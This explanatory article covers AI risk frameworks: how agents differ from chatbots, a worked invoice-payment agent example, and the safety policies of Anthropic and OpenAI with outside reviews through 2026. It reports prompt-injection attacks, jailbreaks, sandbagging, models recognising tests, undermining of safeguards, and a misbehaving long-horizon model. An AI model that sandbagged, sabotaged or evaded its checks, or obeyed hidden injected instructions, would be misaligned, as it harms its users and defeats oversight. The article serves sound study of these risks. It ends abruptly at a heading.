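# Risk frameworks for frontier AI models and AI agents, and the controls that follow from them

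## What sets general-purpose models and AI agents apart, and how a risk framework works

A risk framework for artificial intelligence (AI) is a written set of rules for judging how dangerous an AI system is and deciding what to do about it. Developers, industry bodies and governments have written many since 2023. Some are policies that a company can rewrite at will, while others have the force of law. They cover harms ranging from misdirecting a payment to helping someone build a biological weapon, and their measures range from testing a system before release to halting development. Most frameworks concern general-purpose models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A growing number concern AI agents, which use such a model to carry out tasks on a computer.

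A general-purpose model is trained on broad data so that it can do many different tasks and be built into many different products. The model is only part of what people use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, illustrates this with GPT-5 and ChatGPT. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built by joining several models to a chat window, web access and other software. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, so which models qualify changes as better ones arrive.

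### Why product-safety rules fit these models badly

Product regulation usually begins with an intended use. The maker of a brake or a heart drug states what the product is for, tests a finished design against that purpose, and sells the design it tested. General-purpose models don't fit this pattern. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) calls them "foundation models" rather than "general-purpose" models because the name conveys that the model is unfinished and someone still has to adapt it to a task.

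The developer cannot list a general-purpose model's uses in advance, because the model is adapted to them later and elsewhere. Whether an output is harmful can also depend on where it is used. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, give the example of copywriting, which is as useful to a propagandist as it is for a company's internal newsletter. They also explain why sector-specific rules leave a gap. A rule for power stations does not cover a criminal with an ordinary chatbot account, who belongs to no regulated sector.

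Developers find out much of what a model can do only after training it. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that store what a model has learned), against 1.5 billion in its predecessor, and it could take on a new task from a plain description in the prompt. Bommasani and colleagues recount that nobody had trained it for that or expected it. Many months later, researchers discovered that prompting the model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether abilities appear in sudden jumps. Their case for testing applies even if abilities grow smoothly, because a model might be good at more tasks than any developer could try.

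Systems adapted from a general-purpose model also inherit its flaws. By 2021 almost every leading language-processing system was adapted from one of a few models, such as Google's BERT. Repairing one of these models can improve every product built on it, but a single fault can appear in a bank, a clinic and a school on the same day, and fixing it after release disrupts the services that depend on the model.

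A general-purpose model can also change after sale. The developer can retrain it or connect it to new tools, and customers can often alter it through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Small changes may have odd effects. In one study that Bengio and colleagues report, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models did. A developer can also lose control of a model if its weights leak, because nobody can recall the copies. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on public websites.

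### What an agent adds

An AI agent is a model combined with tools, memory and permissions so that it can plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. The tools may be a web browser, a program that runs code or a link to a payment system. Memory stores notes from one step to the next, and permissions determine which files and accounts the agent may access. Ordinary software connects these parts by running a loop. At each step, the model receives the goal and the current state of the task and produces the next action, then the software executes that action and returns the result to the model. The loop repeats until the task ends.

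Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to draw a sharp line between agents and other software. They named four characteristics that make a system more agentic:

- people give it a goal without specifying how to reach it;
- its actions affect the world with no human in between;
- it behaves as if built to achieve a measurable objective;
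- its decisions depend on one another over a long stretch of time.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a literature review. With a search engine, the user types queries, opens papers and takes notes, while with a more agentic system the user names the topic and receives the review without ever choosing the papers. One objection is that talk of machine agency excuses people from responsibility. Chan and colleagues answer that humans remain responsible, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

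In the same year, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, proposed baseline responsibilities for each party involved with an agent, from the model's developer to the user. The paper's seven practices include checking that an agent suits the task, limiting the actions it can take, making its actions traceable to someone, and keeping the ability to interrupt it.

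In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate AI systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy (how far the system acts without direction), efficacy (how much it can change, and in how consequential a setting), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks it can handle). ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot, scores 2, 2, 3 and 3 respectively. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores 3, 3, 4 and 3. Because these are different models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tools, and the levels are rules of thumb rather than measurements. A profile describes a model in a particular setting, so it changes when the model gets new tools or moves from a simulation to a live network, even if its weights stay the same.

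The added risks come from the same parts that make an agent useful. An agent can delete a file by mistake before anyone notices, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until somebody acts on it. Longer tasks leave more room for mistakes. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will finish a 50-step task only about 60% of the time.

An outsider can also hijack an agent through the text it reads. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, document or email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Anderljung and colleagues describe an email assistant that receives a harmless-looking message and then sends out the user's private data. The attacker needs no password, because the agent already has access. For the same reason, an agent with wider permissions than its task requires can do damage without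 an attacker. Bengio and colleagues cite an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool.

When several agents work on the same job, one agent's error becomes another's input, and agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way. There was little evidence of this from deployed systems at the end of 2025, before the break-ins by AI agents during tests in 2026. Human oversight also tends to weaken, because people hand work to an agent so they don't have to watch each step, which leaves them fewer chances to intervene.

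### The chain from threat model to reassessment

The idea that test results should govern a developer's decisions took shape in 2023. That May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues) set out a workflow in which evaluations before, during and after training inform whether to continue training, whether to release the model and how tightly to guard it. Its authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. Two months later Anderljung and colleagues, who doubted that self-regulation would be enough, argued that governments should be ready to turn such steps into enforceable standards.

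Self-regulation nevertheless came first. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 developers signed voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Many of the promises in these frameworks are if-then commitments, under which the developer will take certain measures if a model proves able to do a certain dangerous thing. The wording varies a good deal between frameworks, but the same seven steps recur.

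1. *Threat model.* This is a stated path by which a model or agent could lead to a specific harm: a person with no training, say, follows a chatbot's instructions and makes a pathogen. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish misuse, where a person intends the harm, from misalignment, where the model applies its abilities harmfully without anyone intending it. The EU AI Act has its own term, systemic risk, for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

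2. *Threshold.* A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Other thresholds rest on the computing power that went into training or on an estimate of the risk itself. Some developers count only marginal risk, the risk that their system adds to what other available systems already pose. On that reckoning a dangerous model may pass because a rival has already released one like it.

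3. *Evaluation.* An evaluation is a test or study of what a model can do, or tends to do, that serves as evidence for a decision. A reassuring result is weaker evidence than an alarming one. The testers may have missed the right prompt, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest a cautious rule: treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, on the assumption that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned.

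4. *Safeguard.* The term covers any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filters, access limits or protection of the weights against theft. Each of these leaks. Researchers have got past refusal training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Developers therefore stack several safeguards, and the risk that remains after all of them is the residual risk.

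5. *Decision.* Someone with authority weighs the residual risk and then releases the model, restricts it or stops. Restrictions take the form of deployment controls, which are rules on who may use a model or agent, with what permissions and after which approval. The evidence may come as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Internal deployment, meaning use by the developer's own staff or systems, can call for a decision as well, since a model that writes the company's code could insert subtle flaws into it. At the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's judgement, before release, that a risk is acceptable.

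6. *Monitoring.* After release, people and software watch what goes into the model, what comes out and what an agent does, and they collect reports of incidents.

7. *Trigger for reassessment.* A new tool, a round of fine-tuning, an incident or a date in the calendar sends the model back through the earlier steps. Change management is the procedure for deciding when an altered model, tool or permission needs new tests, new approval or a return to the earlier version. Shevlane and colleagues suggested measuring the size of a change by the amount of extra training or by the gain on benchmarks, which are standardised tests. The models that researchers had tuned to sound warm would probably have slipped under both measures.

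### The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

In an invented example, a wholesaler of building supplies buys access to a general-purpose model and first uses it as a chatbot. Clerks paste in a supplier's contract and ask when an invoice is due. The model has no access to any other system, so the main threat model is a wrong answer that leads to a late payment and a lost discount. The firm decides that more than 2 wrong answers in 100 would call for extra safeguards. It tests the chatbot on 100 old invoices and finds 3 errors, so it requires the chatbot to quote the relevant clause beside each answer and a clerk to check it. The head of finance approves the tool on those terms, asks staff to report mistakes, and orders a new test whenever the developer changes the model.

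Six months later, the firm connects the same model to its mailbox and payment system to read and pay invoices. The weights are identical, so the developer's tests for help with weapons would give the same results. But the system's autonomy and efficacy have both risen on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, and a new threat model now matters more than late payment. A fraudster sends an invoice with a false notice for the agent, written in white text on a white background, that the supplier has moved to a new bank account.

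The firm now sets its threshold at any ability to send money to an account that no employee has confirmed. It plants 200 such invoices in a test copy of the mailbox, and the agent pays 12 of them. A filter for hidden text reduces that to 2, or 1%. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a fraudster who sends 100 invoices still has a 63% chance that at least one works. A real fraudster would also learn from failures, which the test does not account for.

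So the firm changes the permissions instead. The payment system will accept only accounts that an employee has confirmed by telephone, and it caps the agent's total payments at €500 a day. Both limits are enforced outside the model, so hidden text cannot switch them off. Some risk remains, because a busy clerk may confirm an account without making the call, and an agent that can send email can still be tricked into forwarding a confidential price list. The firm therefore also blocks outgoing mail to unknown addresses, and the head of finance approves a three-month trial. Software logs every message the agent reads and every action it takes, and any clerk can stop it. The agent must be tested again if the firm raises the cap, adds a tool or adopts a new version of the model, or if a payment is diverted. It must also be retested if a supplier decides to let its own agent write the invoices,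 because errors could then pass from one agent to the other.

Neither company can do all of this alone, because the wholesaler cannot see how the developer trained the model and the developer does not know what permissions the wholesaler has granted. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about agents in general, and spreads responsibility across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. Dividing responsibility is most awkward when something changes. If the developer replaces the model without telling anyone, the wholesaler's test results are for a model it no longer uses.

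## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built its safety framework on if-then commitments from the start. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and has revised it eight times, including five times in 2026. The policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version. Anthropic originally promised to stop if its safeguards were not ready, but it had withdrawn that promise by November 2026, when it determined that it had met the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

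### The promise of 2023 and its first use

The first version grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model passed a stated level of ability, for example by being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to adopt a stricter group of safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about what stronger models could do.

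The levels constrained Anthropic because it had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as the research institute GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

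Such specific rules made small lapses easy to spot. After the first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Some tests had also left out standard ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses had created little risk. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months, partly because its testers had been rushed.

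Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The deployment half is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. The company's plan, published the previous October, had four layers:

- access controls, which relax the other safeguards only for vetted users;
- classifiers, which are AI models that screen each prompt and each answer as the main model writes it;
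- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model;
- a rapid response to new jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

The security measures are meant to protect the model weights. Anthropic planned to require several people to authorise access to them. It also planned to use fake weights as bait for intruders.

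In the same month, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. Under that reasoning, Anthropic relied mostly on its classifiers, which turned out to have a large gap.

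### The rewrite of February 2026

By early 2026 Anthropic doubted that the scheme would work at higher levels, partly because the risks were hard to measure. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing did not show that they were dangerous either (Anthropic, 2026). The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, especially since more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution, but because it was uncertain itself, it had a weak case for asking rivals or governments to do the same.

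The other problem was that one company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. ASL-3 had been manageable. But the research organisation RAND considers its SL5 security level, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that governments would be helping by this stage, but the US federal government was not. The company argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

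Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet them easily. It rejected that option as contrary to the policy's spirit and instead rewrote the policy before reaching those levels, which may have been close. Two weeks earlier, the company had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an older threshold for automating entry-level research, but it admitted that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence.

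Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't. It publishes its own goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades itself against them, but says they are not hard commitments.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must describe the threat models, the evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Anthropic must then explain why the benefits justify that risk. For future levels of ability, Anthropic replaced fixed lists of controls with a requirement that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, which is similar to a safety case. This requirement is more flexible than a list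 but harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good argument.

### Four thresholds and their safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Known chemical and biological weapons.** A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. | Make a strong argument that neither use of the product nor theft of the weights makes individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. |
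| **Novel chemical and biological weapons.** A model can stand in for the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and give policymakers proposals for detecting the most worrying threats early. | Make the same argument for well-funded and well-staffed attackers. This probably needs security at around RAND's SL4. |
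| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** A system has enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. | Describe the systems' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk in Risk Reports. | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage, using restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence about their tendencies. |
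| **Automated research.** Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation. | Run ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, assess alignment systematically, improve internal attack testing and publish Risk Reports with outside review. | Make a strong argument that the safeguards hold against state-backed attackers and malicious insiders, and that models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. |

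Anthropic expects its own protections against known weapons to meet the industry-wide standard continuously, but it does not guarantee this. Its own plans differ most from the industry-wide recommendations on automated research. The recommended controls would have to restrain even a developer's chief executive, while Anthropic's own plan is a programme of work that does not specify the level of safety to be reached.

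Anthropic has already changed one of these thresholds. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the novel-weapons threshold covered models that gave significant help towards weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May 2026, the threshold has required less harm (comparable to COVID-19) but more capability (the model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist). It is hard to say which change matters more without knowing how a particular model would score on both.

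The misalignment threshold applies first to AI companies. A model that writes much of a developer's code might influence how the developer trains the next model, or tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether that model is safe.

### What counts as doubled progress

The second route to the automated-research threshold has four conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must look likely to lead to still faster progress.

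Anthropic treats gains in progress as multiplicative. In the policy's example, computing power for training and the efficiency of algorithms each grow 3-fold in an ordinary period, for a combined gain of 9-fold (3 × 3). At double the rate, the company would fit two such periods into the time of one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). An 18-fold gain, though twice as large as 9-fold, would be only about 1.3 times the ordinary rate.

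In the same example, if computing power still grows only 3-fold, better algorithms must supply the remaining 27-fold gain. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms would have to improve at three times their usual rate.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, allows for progress being 2 to 3 times faster. New algorithms need both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling progress through labour alone takes 4 times as much work and tripling it takes 9 times. Cotra roughly estimates that the present increase in labour may be nearer 10 times, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The gap between labour and progress helps explain why Anthropic specifies that doubled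 progress is not the same as doubled productivity.

Anthropic has found the threshold hard to define. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in capabilities, not researchers' output. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply, because the trend might continue without speeding up.

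### Changes, internal models and outside review

A Risk Report covers every model publicly deployed as of a chosen date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers an internal model if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks well beyond those in earlier reports. At a minimum, that includes any internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy.

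If, between reports, Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new risks. For an internal model, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that judgement, so staff may have been using the model for some time before then.

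The rule on altered safeguards is looser. After describing a safeguard in a Risk Report, Anthropic must either keep the safeguard as described or record any noteworthy departure, generally in the next report. Outsiders might therefore wait up to six months to learn of a change. Under the policy, Anthropic expects that lasting changes will not significantly raise the risk, but it commits only to "a strong attempt" to ensure this.

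The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, usually approve a Risk Report and any plans that depend on it. If Anthropic's argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints members of the board, must explicitly approve the report. If Anthropic also judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

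Outside review is required when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They receive a nearly complete copy of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand a review in other circumstances. It had not used this power as of the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the independent AI writer Mowshowitz.

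The first condition depends on Anthropic's own judgment of whether it has crossed the threshold. In a borderline case, where a second opinion would be most useful, the company can conclude that it has not, and then no review is required.

### The August Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. It raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release.

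The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a safety case of eight claims. Anthropic argues, for instance, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment. It then argues that monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe caused by the kinds of misalignment it considers more likely. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That would weaken several of the claims, because they draw on how models behave in tests.

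The report's most serious disclosure was a gap in the ASL-3 safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that it lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people working through outside vendors had access to Claude to give feedback on its answers. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off the biological-weapons classifiers for all their conversations, as well as the logging. Many vendors could not have screened out even fairly unskilled attackers, and Anthropic concluded that a malicious person could probably have been hired.

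Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate attack tests, and 62 from elsewhere. The search provides some reassurance about what contractors did, although it relied on a single model to recognise dangerous biology. It does not make the earlier claim that the safeguards had been working since May 2025 true. Anthropic reported the failure itself, in the document that the new policy had introduced for such disclosures, but for eleven months nobody had noticed that the chosen controls were missing for a large group of users.

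Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", though with less confidence. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based evaluations had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between strong models. Anthropic relied instead on signs of how fast its research was moving, and estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2.

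### METR's reviews and the November finding

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already found in May that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was low (METR, 2026). Anthropic then began revising the text.

METR's access has grown since then. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, in a role it compared to that of examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

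On 5 November METR published two documents drawing on extensive private data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from them, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. The first, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's example, that rate would turn a 9-fold gain into a 76-fold one, compared with the 81-fold gain that marks a doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic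 had not crossed the threshold by July.

The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), uses later evidence. METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3), and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that the acceleration is much clearer when internal models are included. Someone looking only at public models could see one jump and otherwise a steady pace.

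The range is wide, from a 17-fold to a 729-fold gain when applied to the policy's example. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of METR's case, including its reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

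Five days later the company reached the same conclusion on different grounds. In its stock-market filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not because of its current models. A day earlier it had reported that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two positions are compatible because the earlier report concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

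Counting expected progress makes sense in a warning system because a benchmark can show faster progress only after the research behind it has been done, and by then a safeguard may come too late. But forecasts are harder to check than measurements, as Zinner observes. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

The finding triggers Anthropic's own plan for automated research rather than a halt. Parts of that plan were already under way. The company had launched its ambitious security projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company finished building an automated system for finding jailbreaks, after comparing it with public bug bounties for its biological-weapons classifiers. Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for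 suspicious behaviour by people or models.

It is less clear whether the November finding makes outside review compulsory, because that rule applies to a model that Anthropic has judged to be over the threshold, and the finding is about the pace of research. The company has said it is still assessing the implications and will report further. When Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026, the current policy was still version 3.4, so the finding had not yet led to any new rules.

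### The dispute over the dropped pause

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, it has or will soon have a model over the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then match those competitors' safeguards before going ahead.

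Neither promise covers a close race in which some developers are careless, the situation that worried Anthropic when it rewrote the policy. Companies also keep their strongest models private, so clear evidence about a competitor may be hard to get. Since April the policy has included a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause in any circumstances, but this is not a commitment that outsiders can hold the company to.

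Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defence of the rewrite, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Both can be right, because Anthropic did give that warning, but people who joined or supported the company because of its promise to pause had reason to expect a firmer commitment than one it could withdraw as danger approached.

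Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is strongest when competitors are close behind and would continue, but it is a weaker reason for having no fixed stopping point. The company could, for example, have kept a commitment to stop for a limited time while outsiders checked its safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to show that its safeguards were adequate or stop after a finding of dramatic acceleration. Version 3.4 allows it to continue while it carries out its plan and reports on progress.

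Anthropic now wants governments to set limits that would also bind its competitors. In November, its chief executive proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. The company's roadmap also commits it to producing a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

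## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after the first version of Anthropic's policy. Both are voluntary. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. Models at either level need strong safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified what those safeguards should be. In September 2026, OpenAI designated a model as Critical for the first time. It paused parts of the model's training but did not halt all work on it, and began to extend its controls from release to a model's whole life.

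### Which risks the framework tracks

The framework is about severe harm, by which OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- *plausible*: there is an identifiable path from the ability to a severe harm;
- *measurable*: tests can closely track the potential for that harm;
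- *severe*: the harm would reach the scale just described;
- *net new*: people could not already cause it on that scale, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021;
- *instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could stop it.

OpenAI found that biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met all five criteria. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and instead relies on its terms of service and on monitoring how people use the models. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion does not fit the criteria. That follows from the definition of severe harm, but a definition based on deaths and economic damage would exclude a manipulated election, however serious the consequences.

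OpenAI also studies some abilities that it does not yet track because they are hard to measure or cause harm only indirectly. They include sandbagging (doing worse in safety tests than in real use), undermining safeguards, and long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction). These abilities have no High or Critical level. But if a model reaches High in a tracked category, OpenAI must also report on its safeguards against misalignment.

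Fifteen months later, problems with long-range autonomy led OpenAI to suspend staff access to a model trained for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model had failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and software that monitors a whole sequence of actions.

### The High and Critical levels

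A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, while a Critical model creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical** | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without a human once connected to equipment. |
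| **Cybersecurity** | Removes bottlenecks that now limit attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal alone. |
| **AI self-improvement** | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. |

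OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement differs greatly from Anthropic's threshold for the same danger. OpenAI gives the example of making progress in four weeks that would have taken about twenty in 2024, a fivefold speed-up, whereas Anthropic's policy requires a doubling. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is well below OpenAI's figure, although the baselines differ. A superhuman research agent could still put a model at OpenAI's Critical level before progress had sped up fivefold.

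### Two reports and one decision-maker

Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. They decide in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. To estimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, they test a version that rarely refuses and give it the best available supporting software. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people may find better methods later. If the automated results leave doubt, slower studies can follow, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts.

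The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur in a particular deployment and matches each to a safeguard. It must also give evidence that each safeguard works and estimate the residual risk. OpenAI makes separate arguments about malicious users and misaligned models, which together come close to a safety case. For malicious users, it might argue that they cannot get past the model's refusals, that monitors would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it might argue that the model reliably follows instructions or lacks the permissions to do damage.

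The process applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to significant agents that only its staff use. It can apply again when OpenAI adds a major feature, allows fine-tuning, or releases the weights, if the old reports no longer fit. It covers smaller updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. This leaves a gap, because an update can make a model behave worse without making it more capable, as an update to GPT-4o did later the same month.

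A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and recommends what to do. The company's leadership, which stands to gain from a release, appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can accept the residual risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's advice, so the group cannot block a release by withholding it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, but only the board can reverse them.

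### When a rival is less careful

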